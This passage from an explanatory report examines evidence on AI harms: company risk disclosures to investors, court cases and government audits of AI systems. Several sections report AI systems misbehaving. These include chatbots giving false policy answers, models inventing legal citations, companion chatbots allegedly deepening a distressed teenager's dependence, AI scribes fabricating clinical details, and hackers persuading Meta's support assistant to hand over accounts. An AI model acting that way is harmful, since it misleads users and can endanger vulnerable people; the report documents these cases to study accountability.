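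Most of the difference comes from social system harms. By chance, companies would have disclosed the type of harm beforehand for about 49 of these 169 incidents, but they did so for one or two. For system failures, the disclosure rate was only eight points above chance. System failures are so common that shuffling often replaces one with another, which limits how large that difference could be. Even so, the test is much stronger evidence that companies leave out harms to society than that they foresee technical failures well.

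The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had previously disclosed the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures and in none of its social system harms. The figures were 61% and 4% at Meta, and 60% and 0% at Microsoft.

### Why fewer incidents are missed now

Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first six months of 2026. The number of missed incidents hardly changed, staying between about 25 and 35 a quarter. Disclosed incidents, meanwhile, rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The improvement was also uneven:

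| Kind of harm | Missed in the earlier period | Missed in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society, other than economic harm | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies don't seem to have learned mainly from their own failures. When a company had an incident involving a type of risk it had not disclosed, it later disclosed that risk in only 9% of cases. Snap was one of the companies that did. Its February 2023 annual report named no AI harm, its chatbot malfunctioned that August, and in October it warned investors that its AI products might not work as intended.

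Disclosure instead spread across many companies and risk types at once. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 13% of the companies disclosed any AI harm. By the end of 2024, 46% did, and by the third quarter of 2026, 57%. Only one company had disclosed AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons at the end of 2022, but 45% of the companies did in the third quarter of 2026. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar turning point after 2023 among large European companies, which suggests that US rules were not the main cause.

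Companies may have become more aware of AI risks, or they may have adopted the same broad wording. Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They had two language models recheck a sample of 94 covered incidents against the matching warnings. Both models classed 89 of the warnings as describing the harm that had occurred. But one model classed 43 of its 89 matches as general, meaning that the company had warned of the harm only for its AI as a whole or for some other system. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced false answers in long conversations, and the matching warning was "AI algorithms may be flawed."

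Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 matches between an incident and a specific warning. It had told investors that its vehicles would be involved in fatal accidents. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 sampled incidents matched a specific warning, yet the company accounts for more than half of the system failures disclosed since 2024. If the sample is representative, counting only specific warnings would lower the share of all 1,901 incidents covered by a warning from 44.5% to about 22%.

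Earlier research reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure to the risk. AI risk factors could likewise become less informative if every company includes them.

### Providers and deployers

Companies were much more likely to have disclosed the type of risk before an incident when they provided the AI system involved. They had done so for 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it.

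Deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can overlook problems specific to AI, such as a supplier changing a model without telling the companies that use it. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports just before and after the accident. It had disclosed the relevant type of harm before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

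Part of the gap between providers and deployers probably comes from Tesla, which had disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents. The study doesn't count private users as deployers, so a crash in a privately owned Tesla would normally have a provider but no deployer. Company size could also matter, since a warehouse accident that badly injures workers may still be too small to affect an investor's view of Amazon.

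The gap is still a reason for businesses that buy their AI to be cautious, because a supplier's annual report may describe a failure that the buyer's own risk managers have never written down.

### Cost to the company or harm to others?

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mention AI harms in their filings mainly when those harms could cost them money. System failures can bring recalls, lawsuits and lost customers. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or claim compensation. Damage to public debate, by contrast, is spread over millions of people, few of whom could bring a claim.

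The wording of the filings gives this interpretation some support. Of the 383 disclosed incidents examined in the MIT domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, 245 had matching passages that named only the company as the party harmed. However, the SEC requires companies to explain how each risk affects them, so this wording is partly a matter of compliance. Across all 951 disclosed incidents, the passages for 525 named somebody outside the company, so it would be too strong to say that companies leave harm to others out of their filings altogether.

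The 2% figure for social system harms also depends on how precisely a company must name the harm. In its last annual report before the Turkish incident, Alphabet acknowledged that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society". This discloses a risk, but too vaguely to match any of the three social types. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched by the seven MIT domains instead of the 24 types, the share of social system harms missed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share of system failures missed stayed at 33%. But matching by domain also lets a warning about chatbot errors count as a warning about damage to public debate. Even if any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, companies would still miss 33% of social system harms and 20% of system failures.

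The main weakness of the cost explanation is that nobody measured the costs. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether a missed incident cost the company nothing or caused a cost it didn't disclose. The explanation also fits some results poorly. Investors should care about a loss whether the company built or bought the system, yet deployers disclosed much less. Cost remains the most plausible explanation for the missing social harms, but it doesn't account for everything companies omit.

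If it is right, better forecasting by companies would not close the gap, because the rule covers only risks to investors, a standard called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company would also report risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of reporting. European sustainability reporting already uses it, although none of its ten topics is specifically about AI. Allmendinger and colleagues argue for extending double materiality to AI, or for having public authorities fine companies for harming people, which would make those harms financially material.

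Other proposals stay within the existing standard. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want companies to report material AI incidents promptly in a dedicated section of the current report, as they already do for cyberattacks. Such AI incidents would include major outages and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. These reports would reveal more about failures that hurt the company, but probably nothing about the Turkish news sites.

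The SEC is moving towards a narrower use of materiality. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), its chairman discussed a suggestion that companies could omit any required information that isn't material. SEC officials have also raised the idea of standardised baseline risks, according to Jones Day. If all companies could rely on the same baseline, the risks each one added would reveal more about its own concerns than today's long lists do.

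### What companies write after an incident

Companies rarely report AI incidents in their filings to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After the 845 covered incidents, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made changes unrelated to the risk in another 44%.

Meta made one such change in April 2026, after hackers persuaded its AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts. In January, Meta had warned that its AI projects "may introduce" vulnerabilities. In its next quarterly report, it changed this to "have introduced", but didn't mention the stolen accounts in that passage.

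Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched the companies' filings for the 12 months after each incident. Companies identified the incident itself in four cases (1.3%) and reported only a related legal consequence in three more. For 278 incidents, they discussed the same kind of technology or harm without mentioning the event, and for the other 22, the search found nothing relevant. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the last two groups and found no disclosures that the search had missed.

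Chincholikar and Chawla counted general warnings for 278 of 307 incidents (91%), but they accepted any passage that matched either the technology or the harm, and they looked only at filings made after the incident. These choices may explain why their result looks so different from that of Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that half of incidents were missed. When Chincholikar and Chawla required both the technology and the harm to match, the count fell to 84 (27%), fairly close to the rough 22% for specific warnings in the larger study. The two samples overlap, so the results are only partly independent, but both suggest that companies describe something like the actual incident in about a quarter of cases.

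The seven incidents that companies disclosed involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its driverless-taxi unit, Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

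This fits the cost explanation, although three of the seven cases qualified only because they had a legal consequence to report. The severity of the harm might also matter, since companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, but seven cases are too few to show whether that difference is real.

### How share prices react

Share prices offer another way to judge whether AI harms are material, because they reflect what investors consider important. Researchers usually measure the abnormal return, which is the difference between a share's return around an event and the return they would have expected without the event.

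In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents at five US financial firms. A loss of that size would be material. But with only five firms, one that lost most of its value could account for most of the average, so the figure is a poor guide to what a typical incident costs.

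*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines how the stock market responded to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It uses existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well companies managed social risks. Over about two weeks, shares in companies with low ratings did about four percentage points worse than shares in those with high ratings, after adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The link was strongest for ratings of privacy and data security. The price of insurance against a large fall in the shares also rose more for companies that managed social risks badly, but analysts' profit forecasts did not differ in this way. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors had started to worry about rare but expensive AI failures.

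Over the next two years, low-rated companies with high exposure to AI outperformed high-rated ones. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward investors demand for holding riskier shares. It could also mean that investors overreacted to ChatGPT and later corrected themselves. The study measures what investors feared. A fall in share prices when a product is released doesn't show that the feared incidents later happened.

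Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. In *Does AI bring value to firms?*, Wang and Yen found that investors place a positive value on the AI risk factors that companies disclose, which Wang and Yen attribute to investors rewarding awareness of risk. If both findings hold, companies have a financial reason as well as a legal one to warn about AI, even if they have done nothing to reduce the risk.

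Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to study businesses that adopt AI rather than develop it. Investors therefore seem to have worried about the social risks of adopting AI by the end of 2022, when few companies disclosed any AI harm. Allmendinger and colleagues later found that disclosure was weakest among companies that only deploy AI. For these companies at least, a missing warning is poor evidence that investors would have considered the risk unimportant.

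## Court cases

Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't measure what AI incidents cost the companies involved. Court cases sometimes provide that figure through a judgment or settlement. They can also reveal evidence that journalists would never obtain. But few failures reach court, and those that do are not typical.

### What a lawsuit adds, and which failures reach court

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly turns down a loan application. A newspaper can report the applicant's complaint and the bank's denial of it. If the applicant sues, the bank may have to hand over test results and internal emails, and its staff may have to answer questions under oath. A judge or jury can then decide whether the bank was at fault and how much it owes.

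Many lawsuits end well before a court makes a finding of fault. The complaint that opens a case contains only allegations. If the defendant asks for a dismissal, a US judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law, so refusing to dismiss is not a finding of fault. A settlement usually ends the case without any finding, and the parties often keep the sum secret.

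A lawsuit also requires an identifiable victim, a loss the victim can prove and a defendant able to pay. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The victim of a deepfake scam knows how much money was stolen but rarely who took it. If AI-generated propaganda misleads an electorate, no single voter can prove a loss in court.

Legal consequences are uncommon even for incidents that attract publicity. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository. Of these, 42 (21%) led to legal action or a penalty. This category includes fines, arrests, expulsions and formal objections as well as lawsuits, so the share that reached court was probably lower. In total, 74 incidents (37%) led to some kind of sanction or correction, which also includes developers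 fixing the system or organisations abandoning it. Public backlash was more common, at 91 incidents.

The 21% could be too low, because the researchers stopped collecting incidents in November 2024 and a lawsuit can come months or years after the event. It could also be too high for AI failures in general, because the researchers kept only incidents that authorities were investigating or that had caused significant public concern, and these are presumably more likely than most to end in court.

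### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects the resulting cases in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. He normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions.

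The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 for citing the fake decisions and refusing to correct the error, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

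Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Delays in finding cases may explain part of the fall. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months or so. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the courts decided only about 700 of the added cases after 17 May. They must have decided the other 175 or so by that date, before Charlotin found them. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

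Models have also improved less steadily than Charlotin's explanation suggests. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had powered the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Models released since then may well do better.

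If errors were independent, a brief with 20 unchecked citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation at an error rate of 6.57% (1 − 0.9343^20), and about a 22% chance at 1.23%. AI use is also common among lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. So either most lawyers check what they file or many false citations never reach the database, and probably both.

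### Why invented citations are so well recorded

An invented citation is unusually easy to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can look it up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so, because a fake precedent may discredit the whole argument. If the judge confirms the problem, the finding often appears in a public decision that researchers can find by keyword. An invented sales figure in an internal report is less likely to be caught because no opponent is checking it.

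Lawyers and judges still don't catch every AI fabrication in court filings. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers often point out the fakes and judges sometimes find them, but judges have also published faulty rulings after relying on AI. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court asked lawyers to be more diligent, warning of a risk that "such errors will persist undetected".

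Subtler errors are harder to find. If a brief cites a real case for a point the court never decided, a reader has to study the decision to notice. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in legal texts and asked AI systems to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The database also covers misrepresented cases, but courts are less likely to notice them, so a fall in invented cases could hide a rise in misrepresented ones.

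Other trackers use different rules. Law360 Canada reports 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged non-existent cases, with seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 and did not settle the cause in the other 29. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, so not all of its 100 entries are findings that somebody misused AI.

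Most of the people in these records are not practitioners. In Lee's provisional classification, 64% of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and only 18% involve lawyers acting for clients. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. This mix makes the records harder to compare with surveys of executives, because someone using a free chatbot to fight an eviction has no risk manager or company policy.

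Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Lee calls them a significant issue. Neither has the number of AI-assisted filings needed to calculate a rate. The case count is good evidence that sanctions and publicity have not stopped people from filing false citations, but almost no evidence that false citations are more common than biased hiring, for example. Readers of a filing can look up its citations, whereas a rejected job applicant can't look up how the software ranked them.

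### A customer chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight. Its chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied six days after the first purchase and spent months exchanging emails with the airline.

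In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had failed to take reasonable care to give accurate information. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

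For research on failures, this decision is more useful than a news report in that it includes a finding of fault, an exact loss and an email in which the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". But it is no better at explaining the failure, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal could hold the company responsible without knowing whether a language model had invented the policy or an employee had written an outdated script, so another airline can't learn from the case which fault to look for.

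The case also came close to leaving no public record. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and had access to a small-claims tribunal designed to be quick and cheap. Air Canada had offered a $200 coupon, and if it had offered the full difference in price, there would have been no decision. A company that settles complaints promptly may give just as many wrong answers and have no court cases. There seems to be no database of chatbot disputes comparable to Charlotin's.

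### Hiring discrimination

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a much larger case, the court has not yet decided whether discrimination occurred. Workday supplies software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that its recommendation system disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age and disability. US law can prohibit a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

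In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She decided that they shared a central question, whether the system had a disparate impact on them, but did not answer it. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday.

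By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the case against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That month, Workday asked the court to break up the group and to reject wider classes that it said could include millions of applicants. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

The lawsuit has brought out information that applicants could not have found themselves. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes a filing in which Workday said 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software. This is a rare measure of exposure, but employers can reject applicants through the software without using its AI features, which Workday says each customer decides whether to switch on.

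According to Workday's latest filings, the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, fewer than a fifth of these employers were using the features. Workday also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over contains no ages. The court has not ruled on these arguments. If the data does lack ages, the central question would be hard for either side to answer, even with access to internal records.

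The case shows that a supplier can spend more than three years defending a hiring system, whether or not the system discriminates. The number of people who have joined the case doesn't measure how many were harmed by biased software, and the lack of a judgment isn't evidence that the software is fair.

### Copyright

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over its use of their books to train its models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without permission. But he found that Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books to build a permanent library, and that fair use did not excuse this. The ruling resolved only part of the dispute, and the parties later reached a very large settlement.

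Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The case settled before a trial on damages, so no jury decided what the authors had lost.

The plaintiffs might not have had to prove a loss. US copyright law allows courts to award damages set by statute, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, the range is $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic's payment was near the bottom of this range but still very large because it covered so many works.

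Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned how the company obtained its copies of books, not its use of them to train AI. The judge had ruled for Anthropic on the training question. A business that uses Claude to draft letters has a different copyright risk, such as publishing text that closely copies somebody else's work, and the settlement is weak evidence about how often that happens.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

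In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company behind the app that October, alleging that the app's design had encouraged her son's dependence on it and had failed to protect him.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but did not find that the app had caused the death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others that families had brought, without disclosing the terms. As a result, there is no finding in these cases on what caused the deaths, and no public sum to use in comparisons with other AI failures.

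In a second case, both sides drew on the same conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be accurate, and neither shows whether he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

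Causation is much harder to establish here than in *Moffatt*, where a single wrong sentence led to a purchase with a known price. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already at risk. The chat logs still give courts more detail than most incident reports contain. A company that builds companion apps can see before any final judgment that its safeguards can fail in long conversations.

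### Where the large payments fall

McKinsey singled out intellectual property and privacy as risks on which companies' mitigation lags well behind their concern. If companies are neglecting expensive risks, the large payments should fall in these two areas, and to a considerable extent they do. Besides Anthropic's settlement, Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over claims that it had used facial recognition on people's photographs without their consent. In 2021, a court approved a $650 million settlement of similar claims by Facebook users in Illinois.

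| Case | Outcome | Sum | Closest risk on McKinsey's list of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (invented citations) | Finding of bad faith | $5,000 | Inaccuracy (1st) |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (chatbot's wrong answer) | Finding of negligence | 812.02 Canadian dollars | Inaccuracy (1st) |
| *Texas v. Meta* (facial recognition) | Settlement | $1.4 billion | Privacy (4th) |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (pirated books) | Partial ruling, then settlement | $1.5 billion | Intellectual property (5th) |
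| *Mobley v. Workday* (hiring) | No finding on discrimination so far | None so far | Equity and fairness (9th) |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (teenager's death) | Settlement | Undisclosed | Physical safety (14th) |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* (fatal crash) | Jury verdict | $243 million | Physical safety (14th) |

The two cases involving inaccuracy, executives' top worry, led to the smallest known payments in the table. These small payments don't show that the worry is excessive, because inaccurate output mostly costs companies money through wasted work and lost customers rather than through lawsuits. A wrong answer about a medicine could also cost far more than one about an air fare.

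The privacy and copyright payments are large largely because of how the law sets damages. US copyright law and the Illinois and Texas laws on facial recognition set a fixed sum or a maximum penalty for each violation. A small amount per item becomes a huge total when a company copies half a million books or scans millions of faces. Moffatt, by contrast, had to prove the exact amount lost. Two failures that do equal damage can therefore lead to very different payments.

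The companies paying also differ from most of those McKinsey surveyed. Anthropic and Meta built the systems involved and collected data on a vast scale. An insurer or retailer that buys its AI may be right to spend less on managing copyright risk than a developer does. The payments are good evidence that intellectual property and privacy claims can be very expensive, but not that the typical company spends too little on preventing them.

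Physical safety is the clearest mismatch between the survey and the courts. It ranked second from last on McKinsey's list, yet in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed a 22-year-old woman while the car's driver-assistance system was on. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages. Most of McKinsey's respondents probably work for organisations whose AI can't physically injure anyone, so a low average ranking is reasonable, but it would be a poor guide to the risks a carmaker faces.

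Cybersecurity, the second-ranked worry, is missing from the table for a different reason. Unidentified attackers are hard to sue. Customers may sue the company whose data was stolen, but they can win without establishing whether the attacker used AI. Court records are therefore a poor test of whether executives worry too much about AI-enabled attacks.

Insurance claims could fill some of these gaps, because companies file claims for losses that never lead to a lawsuit, including thefts by people they can't identify. But insurers don't appear to have published AI claims broken down by cause and cost. The nearest substitute is Gallagher's survey of insurance professionals, which doesn't include the number of claims or the amounts paid.

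## Audits and compulsory incident reports

Audits and compulsory incident reports depend less than lawsuits and newspaper stories do on somebody noticing a harm and deciding to sue or talk to a reporter. Auditors choose which AI systems to examine, whether or not anyone has complained. A compulsory scheme requires the organisation that makes or runs a system to report certain failures to a regulator, including embarrassing ones. But auditors mostly look for missing safeguards rather than harm, and a reporting scheme covers only the events described in its rules.

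### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75 (30 divided by 40).

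The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed.

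The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Misrouted calls may partly explain why the department received very few complaints during this period.

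The 17 potential problems concern the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods used, and whether employers published the results properly. None is a finding of discrimination, and the quality of an audit does not establish whether the tool itself is fair. All 32 companies had published something, so the sample leaves out employers that ignored the law altogether.

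The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. Because the department relies on complaints and receives few, it would probably not detect widespread non-compliance.

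### Governments without a full list of their AI

Auditors usually need a list of a government's AI tools before they can examine them, and that list is often incomplete. The state Comptroller's office audited New York City's use of AI in 2023 and found in a 2026 follow-up that, as of April, the city had only partly carried out its recommendations. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools and had no formal process for handling the public's concerns. The city pointed out that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

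Compulsory records are also incomplete in the UK. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) explains that central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use in making decisions. They had published only 33 records when a parliamentary committee reported on the matter in 2025. A year later there were 125, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026), and the responsible department told the committee that it knew some were missing.

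In the United States, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 2022 AI inventories of 20 agencies. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they listed, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Two overcounted by listing systems they later decided weren't AI. The Small Business Administration published none of the inventories required from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

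An agency can have a legitimate reason to keep an AI system off a public list. The US tax service had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. The published list therefore left out about half of the uses the tax service knew about.

Some agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales have gaps in their AI registers that are harder to defend. For its *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), the Audit Office of New South Wales examined ten agencies that use AI heavily or could benefit greatly from it. All ten kept a register, but four listed only systems that had gone through the state's formal AI assessment. At those four, a project that skips the assessment also stays off the register, so no one can tell from the register that the assessment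 was skipped.

Incident records are harder to interpret when a government's inventory of its AI systems is incomplete, because nobody can work out what share of the systems fail without knowing how many there are.

### Systems that nobody assessed or monitored

Auditors have also found that many systems lack a risk assessment, and that organisations often don't check how well a system works after they start using it.

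The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 70 government organisations. The auditors asked all 70 for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewed 11 in depth (Netherlands Court of Audit, slides, 2024). The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had been shut down. They had not weighed the risks of more than half of the systems against the benefits, and they didn't know whether 35% of those in use were performing as expected. In some cases they had never set a goal to measure performance against.

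The Australian National Audit Office examined the country's tax office, which had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024. The tax office's rules required an ethics assessment for each model, but 74% did not have a completed one. The auditors looked more closely at the 14 models that the tax office had built and deployed since July 2023 and found no evidence that it was regularly monitoring their performance.

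| Auditor | What it examined | Missing assessments | Missing checks after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | 433 systems at 70 organisations | Risks not weighed for over half | Performance unknown for 35% of systems in use |
| Australian National Audit Office | 43 models at the tax office | No completed ethics assessment for 74% | No evidence of regular monitoring for the 14 newest |
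| Audit Office of New South Wales | 15 projects at ten agencies | No cyber risk assessment for four | No figure |
| Auditor General of Ontario | An identity-checking system | Bias tests on too few people | No plan to monitor bias |

These figures are not failure rates, because complete or missing paperwork, such as an ethics assessment, does not show whether a model treats taxpayers fairly. Most of the Dutch systems supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, where an error may do little damage. The Australian audit was mainly about governance, and the auditors are still developing the skills to test how AI tools work in practice.

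The Dutch figures also depend on what the organisations chose to tell the auditors. Most described their systems as "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that they have an incentive to do so, because a higher rating brings more requirements. The shortage of risk assessments for systems that need them could therefore be worse than reported.

An earlier Dutch audit examined individual systems more closely. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine government algorithms it examined in 2022 failed basic requirements, according to its *ICT and open data* page. Nine hand-picked algorithms can't show how common such failures are across a government, but they show that some untested systems are likely to have real faults.

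Organisations can monitor even systems that process very large numbers of cases. Transport for New South Wales uses AI to look for seatbelt offences in photographs from more than 100 million trips. At least three people review each potential offence before a driver receives a penalty. The agency also carries out regular audits and compares data from several sources, including complaints. If the software began to flag innocent drivers more often, the agency would have a good chance of noticing before the press reported it.

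### Ontario's medical note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) contains stronger evidence of faults, because it reports what AI systems produced in tests. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, wanted to approve a list of "AI scribes", which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. It sent each bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes.

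All 20 systems that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These are shares of systems, not of notes, so twelve systems with a drug error, each tested twice, could mean from 12 to 24 faulty notes out of 40. Two recordings per system are far too few to estimate how often a scribe would get a drug wrong in a real clinic. The bidders also produced their notes offline. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nobody could check whether they had run the recordings several times and sent in the best result. If any did, the test understated the errors.

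The evaluators saw these mistakes before Supply Ontario approved the systems. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while having a presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score for accuracy. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls could still have earned up to 437 points.

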